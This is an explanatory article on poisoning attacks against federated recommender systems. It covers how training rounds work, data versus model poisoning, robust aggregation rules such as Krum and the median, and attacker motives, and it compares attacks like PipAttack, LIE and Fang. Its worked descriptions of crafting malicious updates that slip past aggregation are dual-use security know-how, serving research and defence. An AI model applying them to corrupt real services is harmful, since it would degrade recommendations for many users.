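# Untargeted Poisoning Attacks on Federated Recommender Systems

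## How a federated recommender learns and where an attacker can enter

A recommender system picks the few items in a large catalogue that a user is likely to want, such as films on a streaming site, products in a shop or articles in a news feed. Most recommenders learn to do this from a central store of everybody's clicks, purchases and views. In a federated recommender, each user's history stays on the user's phone or computer. The device computes a small correction to a shared model, and a server combines the corrections from many devices. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces research on the idea from 2019 onward, starting with a method named Federated Collaborative Filtering, and lists privacy rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation among the reasons for interest in federated recommenders.

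The server takes corrections from devices it does not control, so anyone who controls some of those devices can damage what the model learns. Researchers call this poisoning. An untargeted attack aims to worsen recommendations for users in general. An item-promotion attack, such as *PipAttack* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021), aims to get a chosen item into more people's lists, usually while keeping the other recommendations good enough that nobody notices.

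### What the devices share and what they keep

The model consists mostly of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent one user or one item. *Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses 64 numbers per embedding. Training adjusts the numbers until each user's embedding fits those of the items the user likes. Nobody assigns a meaning to any individual number.

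In matrix factorization, the simplest common model, "fit together" means a high dot product. The client (one user's device or account taking part in training) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

score(u, v) = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d

Here u is the user embedding, v the item embedding and d the length of both. The recommender sorts the catalogue by this score and shows the top items, as Rendle (2021) describes in *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback*. Some systems replace the dot product with a neural network, as in the *PipAttack* experiments, and the clients then jointly train the network's weights too.

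The server holds the item embeddings, and every client gets a copy. The user embedding effectively summarizes one person's tastes, so it stays private on the device with that person's history. This split also works after training. In the system that *LightFR* (2022) describes, the client downloads the latest item embeddings and computes scores locally.

### One training round

Training repeats the same round many times, up to 6,000 times in the experiments of Yu and colleagues.

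1. The server selects some clients and sends them the current item embeddings. Yu and colleagues draw 50 clients at random each round, whereas Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective*, send the embeddings to all clients every time.
2. Each client scores items against its private user embedding.
3. The client compares those scores with its own history and computes a gradient: for every number in the embeddings it used, how steeply the error would rise if that number rose.
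4. The client corrects its user embedding on the spot and uploads only the gradients of the item embeddings. This upload is the client's update.
5. The server averages the updates and moves each item embedding a small step against the average gradient:

new v = old v − η × average gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Depending on the system, a client may make several passes over its data before it reports, and it may upload new parameter values instead of gradients, as Mi and colleagues note. Some papers write a sum where others write an average.

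The "error" in step 3 needs a definition, and the data make that awkward. A history of clicks or purchases contains only positive signals. A film that a user never opened may be one she dislikes or one she has not come across. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, deal with this by comparing items in pairs. They assume that a user prefers an item she has interacted with (the positive item) to one she has not (the negative item), and they penalise the model when its scores disagree. Their method, Bayesian Personalized Ranking or BPR, gives each pair the loss

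loss = −log σ(score of positive item − score of negative item)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. They read σ of the score difference as the probability that the user prefers the positive item. If the positive item is far ahead, σ is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0; if it trails, the loss grows. Most attacks on federated recommenders have BPR as their setting, usually with a small extra penalty on large embeddings, which the example below leaves out.

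### A worked update

In an example with embeddings of length two, the user embedding is u = (1, 2). The user has watched film A, with embedding (1, 0), but not film B, with embedding (0, 1). Film A scores 1×1 + 2×0 = 1 and film B scores 1×0 + 2×1 = 2, so the model wrongly ranks film B above film A. The score difference is −1, σ(−1) is about 0.27, and the loss is about 1.31.

For one BPR pair every gradient contains the same factor, 1 − σ(score difference), which here comes to 0.73. It measures how wrong the model was. The gradients are:

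- film A: −0.73 × u = (−0.73, −1.46)
- film B: +0.73 × u = (0.73, 1.46)
- user: −0.73 × (A − B) = (−0.73, 0.73)

The client keeps the third gradient and uploads the first two. Suppose that η is 0.1 and that no other client uploads gradients for these films this round. Subtracting a tenth of each gradient moves film A to (1.07, 0.15), film B to (−0.07, 0.85) and the user embedding to (1.07, 1.93). Film A now scores 1.43 and film B 1.57. This single step closes most of the gap between the scores and lowers the loss to 0.76.

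The client sent gradients for only two films, and both gradients are multiples of the private user embedding. Both facts matter for the attacks an attacker can mount later, and the second means that the upload leaks private information. *A Survey on Federated Recommendation Systems* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a curious server can tell from the non-zero gradients which items a user has interacted with, and can work out ratings from the uploads of two consecutive rounds. Some systems therefore have clients also send gradients for randomly sampled items to hide which ones the user interacted with, though this reduces accuracy somewhat.

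### Two points of entry

An attacker first needs control of some clients, which are then called malicious clients. (Many papers call them "Byzantine clients", after the distributed computing term for machines that may behave in any way.) On a shopping site, the attacker can register new accounts (Zhang et al., 2025). *FedAttack* (Wu, Wu et al., 2022) instead assumes that the attacker hacks the devices of existing users, which also provides realistic histories. In both cases, a malicious client receives the current item embeddings whenever the server selects it, just as an honest client does.

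The first point of entry is the history on the device. In data poisoning, the attacker falsifies the training examples but leaves the training procedure alone. Suppose the client in the example were malicious and swapped the labels, so that film B counted as watched and film A as not watched. The score difference becomes +1, and the factor 1 − σ(1) is 0.27. The client then correctly computes a gradient of (0.27, 0.54) for film A from the false labels, and the server's subtraction pushes film A away from this user's tastes. The damage from each false pair is limited because the factor can never exceed 1, so no pair can produce an item gradient longer than the user embedding. *FedAttack* also falsifies the training examples, but chooses them more carefully than a plain swap does.

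The second point of entry is the upload. In model poisoning, the attacker ignores the training examples and writes the update directly, so the update need not correspond to any history or loss. The malicious client can send (40, −90) for film A, and can send a gradient for every item in the catalogue even though its user has interacted with only ten. Model poisoning includes data poisoning as a special case, because an attacker who can write any update can also write the one that false examples would have produced. Data poisoning can't produce every update that model poisoning can, but its updates are harder to detect because they come from the ordinary training code.

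The server cannot directly detect either. To check an update, it would have to recompute the update from the client's history and user embedding, which the system is designed to keep on the device. The server can only examine the updates it receives and compare them with one another.

When the server samples clients, malicious ones can act only in the rounds when it selects them. If 1% of clients are malicious and the server draws 50 per round, as in the main experiments of Yu and colleagues, a round contains 0.5 malicious clients on average, and about 60% of rounds contain none. An attack has to do its damage in the other 40%, and that damage has to last through the corrections honest clients make in between.

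### How the server combines updates

An attacker can exploit the averaging in step 5. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that one malicious participant who knows the other updates can set the average to any value. For example, four honest clients might send gradients of −1.0, −0.7, −0.6 and −0.2 for the first number in an item's embedding. These average about −0.6, so the server would raise the number. If a fifth client is malicious and wants the average of all five gradients to be +0.5, the total must be 2.5. The honest gradients add up to −2.5, so the attacker sends 5.0, and the server lowers the number instead.

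Robust aggregation rules are meant to limit what such an outlier can do. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the median and the trimmed mean, and Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum. Krum requires an estimate of f, the number of malicious clients among the n that report. It scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates nearest to it, so a low score means the update is close to many others. Multi-Krum extends this to several updates; the version in the table averages those with the lowest scores, as in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022). The last column applies each rule to the five gradients above.

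| Rule | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | It adds up the updates and divides by their number. | +0.50 |
| Median | It takes the middle value, separately for each number in the embedding. | −0.60 |
| Trimmed mean | It drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each number and averages the rest (here it drops one at each end). | −0.50 |
| Krum | It keeps the single update with the lowest score and discards all the others (here f = 1). | −0.70 |
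| Multi-Krum | It averages several updates with the lowest scores (here two). | −0.65 |
| Norm bounding | It shrinks every update that is longer than a threshold down to that threshold, then averages (here the threshold is 1). | −0.30 |

All five robust rules produce an output with the correct sign. But the example is an easy case, with one crude attacker and four honest clients who roughly agree. It also doesn't show a difference between the rules that appears with longer embeddings. The median and the trimmed mean treat each number separately, so their output can mix values from different clients and may not match any update a client sent, while Krum always returns one client's whole update.

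### How researchers measure the damage

To test whether an attack worked, researchers hide one item from each user's history, normally the most recent, and train on the rest. The model then ranks the hidden item among items the user has not interacted with. HR@K, the hit ratio, is 1 if the hidden item is in the top K and 0 otherwise. nDCG@K (normalized discounted cumulative gain) also rewards a high position. With one hidden item at rank r, it equals 1/log₂(r + 1) if r is at most K, and 0 otherwise. Papers report the average of each measure over users, and the attack papers exclude malicious clients from that average.

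Scores depend a good deal on how many other items the hidden item is ranked against. Yu and colleagues rank it against every item in the catalogue that the user has not interacted with, whereas the 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues uses 100 such items drawn at random. Random ranking would put the hidden item in the top ten of 101 about one time in ten, so an HR@10 near 0.1 in that setup means the model ranks no better than chance. In a catalogue of several thousand films, the chance level is well below one in a hundred.

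Suppose one user's hidden film ranks third before an attack. Her HR@5 is 1, and her nDCG@5 is 1/log₂(4), or 0.5. If the attack pushes the film down to seventh, HR@5 and nDCG@5 both drop to 0. HR@10 stays at 1, while nDCG@10 falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

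## Why an attacker would degrade a service instead of promoting an item

An untargeted attack aims to lower recommendation quality, as measured by HR@K or nDCG@K, which is an unwelcome side effect for an attacker promoting an item. A studio that pushes its own film into people's lists, for example, needs those people to keep using the recommender, so it wants the other recommendations to stay good. An untargeted attacker has nothing to sell through the service, so the motive is less clear, and published work offers little explanation.

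### The two objectives

Item-promotion attackers measure success by exposure. For a chosen item t, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users*, count only the genuine users who have not yet interacted with t:

exposure = users with t in their top K ÷ all users counted

The attacker wants to bring this fraction close to 1 and leave the rest of each list alone. An untargeted attacker's objective contains no item at all:

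damage = L(user 1) + L(user 2) + … + L(user n)

Here L is a user's recommendation loss, for instance the BPR loss, and the sum runs over the benign users.

In the earlier example, the user's hidden film ranks third. If an attacker places one promoted film at the top of her list, the hidden film slips to fourth. Her HR@5 is still 1, and her nDCG@5 falls from 0.5 to 0.43. Only users whose hidden film ranked fifth lose their hit. A well-executed promotion therefore lowers accuracy only slightly, even when it reaches every user, whereas an untargeted attacker tries to push the hidden film far down the list, for example to rank 700.

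| | Item promotion | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker tries to raise | Exposure of a chosen item | Loss of every benign user |
| Other recommendations | Should stay accurate | Should get worse |
| What the attacker can check | Whether the item appears in the malicious clients' own lists | Very little, because benign users' losses stay on their devices |
| Who is supposed to gain | The item's seller | A rival service |

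*PipAttack* is an example of an attack that pursues exposure and accuracy together. Zhang and colleagues let the malicious clients train honestly for several epochs (an epoch is a pass through the training data). After that, the clients send updates that they compute from a loss with three parts:

L = L_exp + α L_pop + γ L_dis

The first term, L_exp, falls as the malicious clients' own predicted scores for the chosen item rise. Used alone, it works much like fake viewing records. The model learns that these users like the item and starts to recommend it to people with similar tastes. On a large service, honest users would dilute this effect.

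L_pop makes promotion easier by exploiting recommenders' tendency to over-recommend popular items, whose embeddings lie close together. The attacker looks up popularity in public information such as music charts or sales counts, and trains a small neural network to predict an item's popularity level from its embedding. The malicious updates then move the chosen item's embedding until the network classifies it among the most popular.

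L_dis is the distance between a false update and the average of the updates that the malicious clients would have sent if they were honest. It limits the other two terms, and the weights α and γ set the balance among the three.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on film ratings from MovieLens and phone-related products from Amazon, promoting the least popular item in each catalogue. When 10% of users were malicious for the films and 5% for the products, the item was in every user's top five after about 40 epochs, and accuracy remained competitive. The distance term also made the malicious gradients resemble benign ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.005 with the term and 0.177 without it.

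### The precedent in centralized recommenders

Both objectives are older than federated recommenders. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, formulated them for a service that stores everyone's star ratings centrally and predicts the missing ones. In what they call an availability attack, the attacker wants to make the system useless. Its score adds up, over all user–item pairs without a rating,

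(prediction after the attack − prediction before it)²

In an integrity attack, the attacker wants to raise or lower the popularity of particular items. The attack's score is the sum of the predictions for those items after the attack, weighted positively for items to promote and negatively for items to demote. Li and colleagues also define a hybrid score, μ₁ × availability + μ₂ × integrity.

The sign of μ₁ distinguishes two kinds of attacker. Suppose two users have rated neither film X nor film Y, and the service predicts ratings of 2 and 3 stars for X and 4 stars from both users for Y. A careful attacker raises both predictions for X to 4 and leaves those for Y unchanged. A crude attacker makes the same change to X but also lowers both predictions for Y to 1.

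| Score | Careful attack | Crude attack |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 5 | 23 |
| Integrity (X has weight 1) | 8 | 8 |
| Hybrid, μ₁ = 0.1 and μ₂ = 1 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Hybrid, μ₁ = −0.1 and μ₂ = 1 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

When μ₁ is positive, the attacker wants to promote X and damage the other recommendations, so it prefers the crude attack. It prefers the careful attack when μ₁ is negative. Li and colleagues describe this second case as leaving a "light trace", because the attacker disturbs the other recommendations less to avoid detection. *PipAttack* has the same aim, but its distance term constrains the updates rather than the predictions.

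The availability score is a flawed measure of harm because it can be high even when no user's ranking changes. An attack that lowered all four predictions by one star would score 4, yet each user would still see Y ranked above X. Papers on federated recommenders mostly avoid this problem because they measure damage by where a hidden item ends up in the ranking.

To find the best fake ratings, Li and colleagues start with invented users who rate random items at random. They train the recommender on the real and fake ratings together, calculate how changing each fake rating would affect the attacker's score, and adjust the ratings to raise that score while keeping them within the permitted range. Then they retrain and repeat. Another method produces fake users who behave much like normal ones.

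All this requires the complete table of ratings, the learning algorithm and its settings. Li and colleagues assume the attacker has all three and defend this as a worst case, following the rule in security research of presuming that the adversary knows the system. In a federated recommender, no participant has the complete table, not even the server, so Yu and colleagues rule out such attacks there. The two objectives still apply, but an untargeted attacker cannot compute the total loss and has to find a substitute for it.

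### Stealth and difficulty

An untargeted attacker can disguise the updates but not the damage, since damage that nobody noticed would hardly be worth causing. A promotion attack can succeed unnoticed, though this is not guaranteed. *Spattack* (Yan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared eight promotion attacks on MovieLens data with only 0.1% of clients malicious, or about six. (An unrelated untargeted attack is also called Spattack.) *PipAttack* again got its item into every user's top five, and HR@10 fell from 7.8% to 7.2%. Three other attacks barely changed accuracy but reached almost no users.

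*PipAttack* reduces hits by about a tenth, roughly what one would expect if one extra item took one of the ten places in every user's list. An earlier promotion attack, A-hum, did more damage, cutting HR@10 by a fifth on data from the games shop Steam.

Yan and colleagues propose an attack that avoids most of this drawback by promoting an item to a subgroup of users. Their example is a seller of health supplements who targets older people by finding users who have interacted with medications or canes. On the MovieLens data, the attack put the promoted item in the top five recommendations for everyone in the chosen group and 4% of other users, and HR@10 did not fall.

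Yan and colleagues conclude more generally that targeted attacks are typically stealthier and more harmful in practice, because they can bias what people see without anyone noticing. Their results support the claim about stealth but don't compare the harm of targeted and untargeted attacks, because every attack in the comparison promotes items. The conclusion appears in a review of related work with no source cited for it, and the references beside it seem to be swapped, since *PipAttack*, a targeted attack, is cited as an example of an untargeted one.

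Untargeted attacks may be easier to notice than attacks that promote an item, but they may also be harder to attribute. An operator who sees an obscure product in everyone's list can immediately suspect whoever benefits from its sales. A general decline in quality has many innocent explanations, such as a change in the catalogue or a software fault, and even an operator who suspects sabotage has no product to trace back to a beneficiary.

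Yu and colleagues consider an untargeted attack harder than promoting an item. A promoter has to change the model's output for a few items, whereas an untargeted attacker has to spoil it for arbitrary users and items. It is also harder for an untargeted attacker to tell whether the attack is working. A promoter can check whether the item appears in the malicious clients' own recommendation lists, but an attacker using newly registered accounts has no real user preferences against which to test whether recommendations have become worse. An attacker who has taken over real users' devices can use their histories as a small test sample.

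The shares of malicious clients in published attacks are consistent with this, although the experiments differ too much for a strict comparison. Yin and colleagues used 0.05% malicious clients to promote an item to over 70% of genuine users on data from the review site Yelp. On a service with a million clients, that share would be 500 accounts. The 1% that Yu and colleagues treat as realistic for an untargeted attack would be 10,000.

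### Where the competition motive comes from

The attacker most often proposed in papers on untargeted attacks is a rival company. *Robust Federated Recommendation System* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) says that an "unscrupulous competitor" can easily create a small number of malicious clients, and that a recommender that makes irrelevant suggestions will soon lose its reputation and its users' trust. It cites research on attack methods and recommender security here, but names no company or incident. In its experiments, 20%, 30% or 40% of clients are malicious, which is reasonable for testing a defence but is not a small number of clients on any large service.

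Wu and colleagues' *FedAttack* suggests that an attacker's wish to degrade a recommender "may be due to the cut-throat competitions among companies". Its only citation for this is a 2015 article by Mahajan and Sharma on malicious insiders in cloud computing, which concerns a different attacker and a different kind of system. An insider already has legitimate access to the systems of the organisation he harms, while a rival recommender service would have to get in from outside, through accounts or hacked devices.

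Later surveys drop the "may", and repetition seems to have turned a plausible guess into a claim about what usually happens. Sun and colleagues state, without a source, that untargeted attacks "are usually conducted by competing companies". Elsewhere in the same survey they cite *FedAttack* for the idea that participants might want to ruin a competing company's recommendations, and Fangzhao Wu is an author of both works. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) says that a platform's competitors are often behind such attacks, also without a source. Supporting "usually" or "often" would require a record of attacks whose perpetrators are known, and neither survey offers one alongside the claim.

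Yu and colleagues write that a lasting untargeted attack "will lead to severe losses of customers and revenue" for the service provider. They cite Li and colleagues, who wrote only that damage to a recommender's credibility could lead to significant economic loss. Li and colleagues gave no figures and applied the claim equally to item promotion and availability attacks.

The literature on promotion cites real events, though only as analogies. To show that manipulators like to single out particular groups, Yan and colleagues mention marketers who aimed dietary supplements at older people, and Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook to target segments of American voters. Neither case involved poisoning a recommender, but both are evidence that people will pay to put a chosen message in front of a chosen audience. The papers that attribute untargeted attacks to competitors offer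 no comparable example of a company paying to make a rival's recommendations worse.

### What a rival would gain

Without such cases, one can at least ask whether the motive makes economic sense. A seller's return from promotion is simple to write down:

seller's gain = extra people who see the item × share who buy × profit per sale

Nobody else collects this money. The film company in the example that Yin and colleagues give, which promotes its own films in a film recommender, keeps whatever the extra viewers bring in. A rival platform's return has a leak in it:

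rival's gain = users who leave × share who move to this rival × profit per user

If an attack drives 20,000 users away from a film service and they spread evenly over three competitors, the competitor that paid for the attack gains fewer than 7,000 of them. The other two gain the rest without paying. Some users may also give up on such services altogether. The motive is most credible in a market with only two large services, where the attacker would miss out on far fewer of the departing users. A platform may also earn more from a new subscriber over several years than a seller earns from one sale, which could make up for many of the users it fails to gain.

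The calculation depends on how many users leave, which none of these experiments measures. Researchers replay stored film ratings or purchases, so they cannot observe whether users would cancel a subscription when recommendations get worse, or decide the suggestions were never much good and stay anyway.

The literature on promotion attacks also assumes, without testing it, that the size of a recommender's user base depends on its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker should protect accuracy because only a highly accurate recommender has many users to whom an item can be promoted. If users stay with a service whatever it recommends, an attacker promoting an item doesn't need to protect accuracy, and an attacker degrading the service has little to gain.

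A seller who wants to hurt a competing product on the same platform does not need an untargeted attack, because the seller can demote that product. Li and colleagues include demotion in their integrity attack, and Zhang and colleagues note that it works analogously to promotion. Degrading the whole service would also harm the platform where the seller does business, so it is mainly outsiders who have a motive to do it.

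Both kinds of attacker need resources to carry out an attack. Yin and colleagues point out that taking over genuine users is difficult or expensive, because the attacker must either use sophisticated techniques and keep avoiding detection or pay the users to cooperate. Fake accounts take fewer resources because a single device can impersonate many users. Wang and colleagues add that an attack does more damage the longer it stays undetected. This matters especially to a rival platform, which has to keep the recommendations bad until people give up on the service, whereas a seller promoting a film may need only the weeks around its release.

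The competition motive would fit a recommender that several companies train together, without exchanging their users' data, better than the usual kind trained on many individual devices. Sun and colleagues distinguish these two arrangements. The first has relatively few participants, each with a lot of data, and some of them may well compete with one another. A dishonest company would need no fake accounts, and if it were one of five participants, it alone would make the malicious share 20%. It would also receive the damaged model, so it would gain only if it could fall back on a good model of its own. The untargeted attacks that Wu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues propose assume that each client is an individual user, so they do not cover this case.

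### Why fewer researchers study untargeted attacks

Direct profit explains much of researchers' preference for studying promotion. Yin and colleagues acknowledge both targeted and untargeted attacks but study only targeted ones, arguing that these are a great threat because they benefit the attacker directly. Habit probably plays a part too. The early attacks on centralized recommenders that Wang and colleagues review include the bandwagon attack, which uses fake profiles to tie a target item to popular ones. Researchers who moved on to federated recommenders could continue studying the same problem.

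Two surveys of federated recommenders include more work on targeted attacks than on untargeted ones. In their table of representative security research, Sun and colleagues list three works on targeted attacks and one, *FedAttack*, on an untargeted attack. Mi and colleagues, writing in 2025, discuss eight works under targeted attacks and five under untargeted ones, but they describe one of the five, ConDA, as a way to make aggregation robust, which leaves four attacks. The ratio has therefore fallen from 3:1 to 2:1, though the numbers are very small. Surveys are also selective, and paper counts reflect researchers' interests rather than attackers' behavior.

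Untargeted attacks appeared early in research on federated recommenders. In 2020, Chen and colleagues tested one in which malicious clients compute their gradients correctly and then reverse the sign, so that each update pushes the model away from what the client's data support. They left defence against targeted attacks to future work. *PipAttack*, which promotes a chosen item, followed in 2021 and describes itself as the first systematic approach to poisoning federated recommenders.

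A year later, Wu and colleagues presented *FedAttack* as, to their knowledge, the first untargeted poisoning method for federated recommendation, although they cite the paper by Chen and colleagues on another point. The claim holds if it refers only to attacks designed specifically for recommenders, because Chen and colleagues took theirs from general research on distributed learning so that they had attacks to defend against.

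## How the threat differs from poisoning in ordinary federated learning

Researchers studied poisoning attacks on federated learning in general before they studied attacks on recommenders. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reviews the earlier work on untargeted attacks. In a typical experiment from that work, 50 to 100 clients all take part in every round, and the attacker controls 20% to 50% of them. The clients usually train a shared classifier, such as one that recognises handwritten characters, and each update covers every parameter of the model. Federated recommenders differ on most of these points, in ways that both help and hinder the attacker.

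### Few malicious clients among very many

Mi and colleagues say a federated recommender can have millions of clients. An attacker would need 200,000 devices to control 20% of a service with a million users. Yu and colleagues consider control of about 1% of clients realistic, and so do Yi, Yao and colleagues (2022), who attack a federated news recommender in *UA-FedRec*.

With so small a share, the attacker misses most rounds, as the earlier example with 50 clients per round showed. If a share m of the clients is malicious and the server draws n clients at random, the chance that a round contains at least one is

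1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

In that example m = 0.01 and n = 50, so the probability that a round contains at least one malicious client is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395. About 31% of rounds contain exactly one and 9% contain two or more. Over 6,000 rounds, the most that Yu and colleagues run, the attacker sends about 3,000 of the 300,000 updates.

| Malicious share | Clients per round | Average number malicious | Rounds with at least one |
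|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 92.3% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.5 | 39.5% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 0.01% | 50 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 0.5 | 39.3% |

The last row has a much larger round because real systems may use one. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) simulated the training of an Apple model and got good results with 5,000 to 10,000 devices per round. When the server draws 5,000 devices, an attacker who holds 0.01% of all devices gets into about as many rounds as one who holds 1% when the server draws 50. But each malicious update is one of 5,000 instead of one of 50, so an update of ordinary size has a hundredth of the influence on the average.

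Shejwalkar and colleagues found that the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference to most attacks. The exception was model poisoning against plain averaging, which does not limit the size of an update, so a single malicious client can wreck the model in one round. Larger rounds help the attacker in this case because they make the server more likely to pick a malicious client.

### Half of the model stays out of reach

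A malicious client that helps to train an image classifier receives the whole model. The attacker can run it on test images to see how much damage the last update did. In a federated recommender, the attacker sees only the item side of every score, because honest users' embeddings stay private.

The split also gives honest users some protection. If an attack reversed the sign of every number in every item embedding, every ranking would be reversed. But each client could restore its own ranking by reversing its user embedding too, since (−u)·(−v) = u·v, and ordinary local training would push the user embedding in that direction whenever the server selected the client. A client could likewise undo any rotation of the item embeddings by rotating its user embedding the same way. To do lasting damage, an attack has to change where items lie relative to one another. ClusterAttack, by Yu and colleagues,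 does this by pulling item embeddings into dense clusters.

News recommenders are a partial exception. In the systems that Yi and colleagues attack, a shared neural network computes each user's embedding from the articles they have read. Clients send updates for this network to the server, so an attacker can also corrupt the user embeddings.

### Updates that touch few items

Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat the sparsity of updates as the main difference between federated recommendation and other federated learning. They call aggregation dense if every client can usefully update every parameter, and sparse if there is at least one parameter that only some clients can usefully update. Aggregation of item embeddings is clearly sparse.

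How sparse the clients' updates are depends on the catalogue. In the film data that Yu and colleagues use, an average user has rated 166 of 3,706 films, so about two of the 50 clients in a round have rated a typical film. In their check-in data from the location-sharing site Gowalla, an average user has visited 53 of 40,981 places, and a typical place gets an update from a visitor in only about one round in 15. BPR training also updates randomly chosen negative items, which roughly doubles the number of updates each item receives. A malicious client can send a gradient for every place at once, so its update may be the only one for thousands of places, even though it is just one client in 50. Zhang and colleagues prove that this leaves items with few users especially exposed.

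Sparsity also causes problems for robust aggregation. If two clients send gradients for a film and the other 48 send zeros, the median is zero and the film's embedding never changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore apply each aggregation rule to one item at a time and count only the clients that have interacted with it.

A client that updates the whole catalogue stands out next to one that updates 166 films, so Wu and colleagues designed *FedAttack* to change only a few items per client. In some versions of Zhang and colleagues' Spattack, no malicious client updates more items than the most active honest user. Many systems add decoy items for privacy, which makes the number of updated items less informative because the server can't tell a long list of decoys from a long list of targets. A client that updates everything can still look suspicious, since, as Mi and colleagues point out, decoys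 on that scale would reduce accuracy and congest the network.

### Honest users who look like attackers

Most robust aggregation rules depend on honest updates resembling one another, but in a recommender they often don't, because people's tastes differ. Yu and colleagues compressed the gradients from their experiments so they could plot them, and found that the malicious ones lay among most of the honest ones, while some honest gradients lay far outside. In similar plots, Wu and colleagues found that most of the outliers came from honest clients. A server that discards outliers would therefore mostly discard updates from people with unusual tastes.

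Clients also differ in how much data they have. Yi and colleagues report an average of 23 training examples per user in data from a Microsoft news app, with a maximum of 691. Many federated systems give more weight to clients that report more examples, so an attacker can report a high number and still look like a keen reader. Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend limiting the size of each client's dataset as a simple defence against data poisoning. In a news app, a limit low enough to hinder an attacker would probably also reduce what the heaviest readers contribute.

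Clicks are also noisy. People open articles by accident and scroll past films they would have enjoyed, so honest clients already supply many wrong labels. Suppose 10% of all training pairs are wrong, and 1% of clients swap all their labels. The share of wrong pairs rises to 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 90% = 10.8%. A model that copes with 10% wrong pairs will barely be affected by the increase. Both Wu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues cite such noise as a reason recommenders are hard to poison.

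Noise also makes weak attacks somewhat harder to detect. Wu and colleagues trained a detector on examples of malicious gradients, but it had difficulty recognising two crude attacks, label flipping and Gaussian noise. They note that earlier work on general federated learning had found the opposite.

### How the general attacks work

Five attacks from general federated learning serve as the usual comparisons in papers on recommenders.

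- **Label flipping** is data poisoning. In a classifier with C classes numbered from 0, the attacker changes class y to C − 1 − y, so a handwritten 3 becomes a 6. In a recommender, the attacker swaps positive and negative items.
- **Gaussian** attackers compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of normal gradients and send random numbers from a bell curve with that mean and spread.
- **LIE**, short for "Little Is Enough", sends μ + zσ. The attacker calculates z from the numbers of honest and malicious clients, aiming for a shift small enough to pass as normal variation.
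- **Fang**, named after its first author and also known as STAT-OPT, pushes each number by a fixed amount γ against the sign of the honest average. The attacker looks for a γ that gets past the server's aggregation rule.
- **DYN-OPT** sends μ + γω, where the attacker computes the direction ω from the data and then finds the largest γ that gets past the rule.

Such attacks need many clients because each malicious gradient must stay close to the honest ones to escape detection. The four honest gradients from the earlier aggregation example, −1.0, −0.7, −0.6 and −0.2, have a mean of about −0.63 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. With z = 1, a LIE attacker sends −0.34, which is within the range of the honest values. If one of 50 clients in a round with this mean and spread is malicious, the average moves by 0.29 ÷ 50, or about 1% of its size. With ten malicious clients, it moves by about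 9%.

Sparse updates weaken these attacks further. An attacker who can't see honest updates has to estimate μ and σ from what the malicious clients would have sent if they were honest. In the film data, an attacker who controls 1% of users has 60 clients. If 1% of users have rated a film, there is a 55% chance that none of those 60 clients has rated it. Ignoring random negatives, μ and σ are then both zero, so LIE sends zeros. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that Fang's malicious gradients shrink towards zero because the method ignores sparsity.

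### How well they transfer to recommenders

The table shows the relative change in accuracy under each attack when the server has no defence. Yi and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked article above a randomly chosen unclicked one. The other three columns use HR@5.

| Attack | Wu and colleagues: films, 1% malicious | Yu and colleagues: films, 1% | Yi and colleagues: news, 1% | Zhang and colleagues: games, 3% |
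|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | +1.5% | +0.3% | −0.1% | −16.4% |
| Gaussian | +2.2% | +0.2% | −0.1% | −14.8% |
| LIE | −1.5% | −8.2% | −10.8% | −15.1% |
| Fang | −2.2% | −14.4% | −5.7% | −95.1% |
| DYN-OPT | −3.0% | – | – | – |

At 1%, label flipping and Gaussian noise had almost no effect, and accuracy rose slightly in the film tests. Wu and colleagues suggest that a little disturbance may make the model more tolerant of noisy behaviour. Chance seems a simpler explanation, because HR@5 rose from 0.0135 to at most 0.0138, or about two more users with a hit among some 6,000 honest users. With a different model, BERT4Rec, both attacks lowered HR@5 slightly.

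LIE and Fang can still harm recommenders. On film data, with 1% of clients malicious, they reduced the hits of Yu and colleagues' recommender by 8% and 14% respectively, though ClusterAttack reduced them by 31%. On news data, LIE cut AUC from 66.7% to 59.5%. Because random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, this removed 43% of the model's advantage over guessing. A plausible reason for the large drop is that news recommenders are less sparse. They compute an article's embedding from its text with a shared neural network, so every client's update affects the same weights, much as in an image classifier.

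The games column uses data from the shop Steam, where even label flipping does damage. Zhang and colleagues use three times the share of malicious clients and have every client take part in every round, so the attacker never has to wait for the server to select its clients. They also suggest that Steam is vulnerable because its users have interacted with few games. On film data in the same set-up, label flipping and LIE each reduce hits by about 2%, and Fang reduces them by 9%.

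The claim that general attacks fail against recommenders holds only for the two crudest attacks, and only when a small share of clients is malicious. More sophisticated attacks do moderate damage, and occasionally a great deal.

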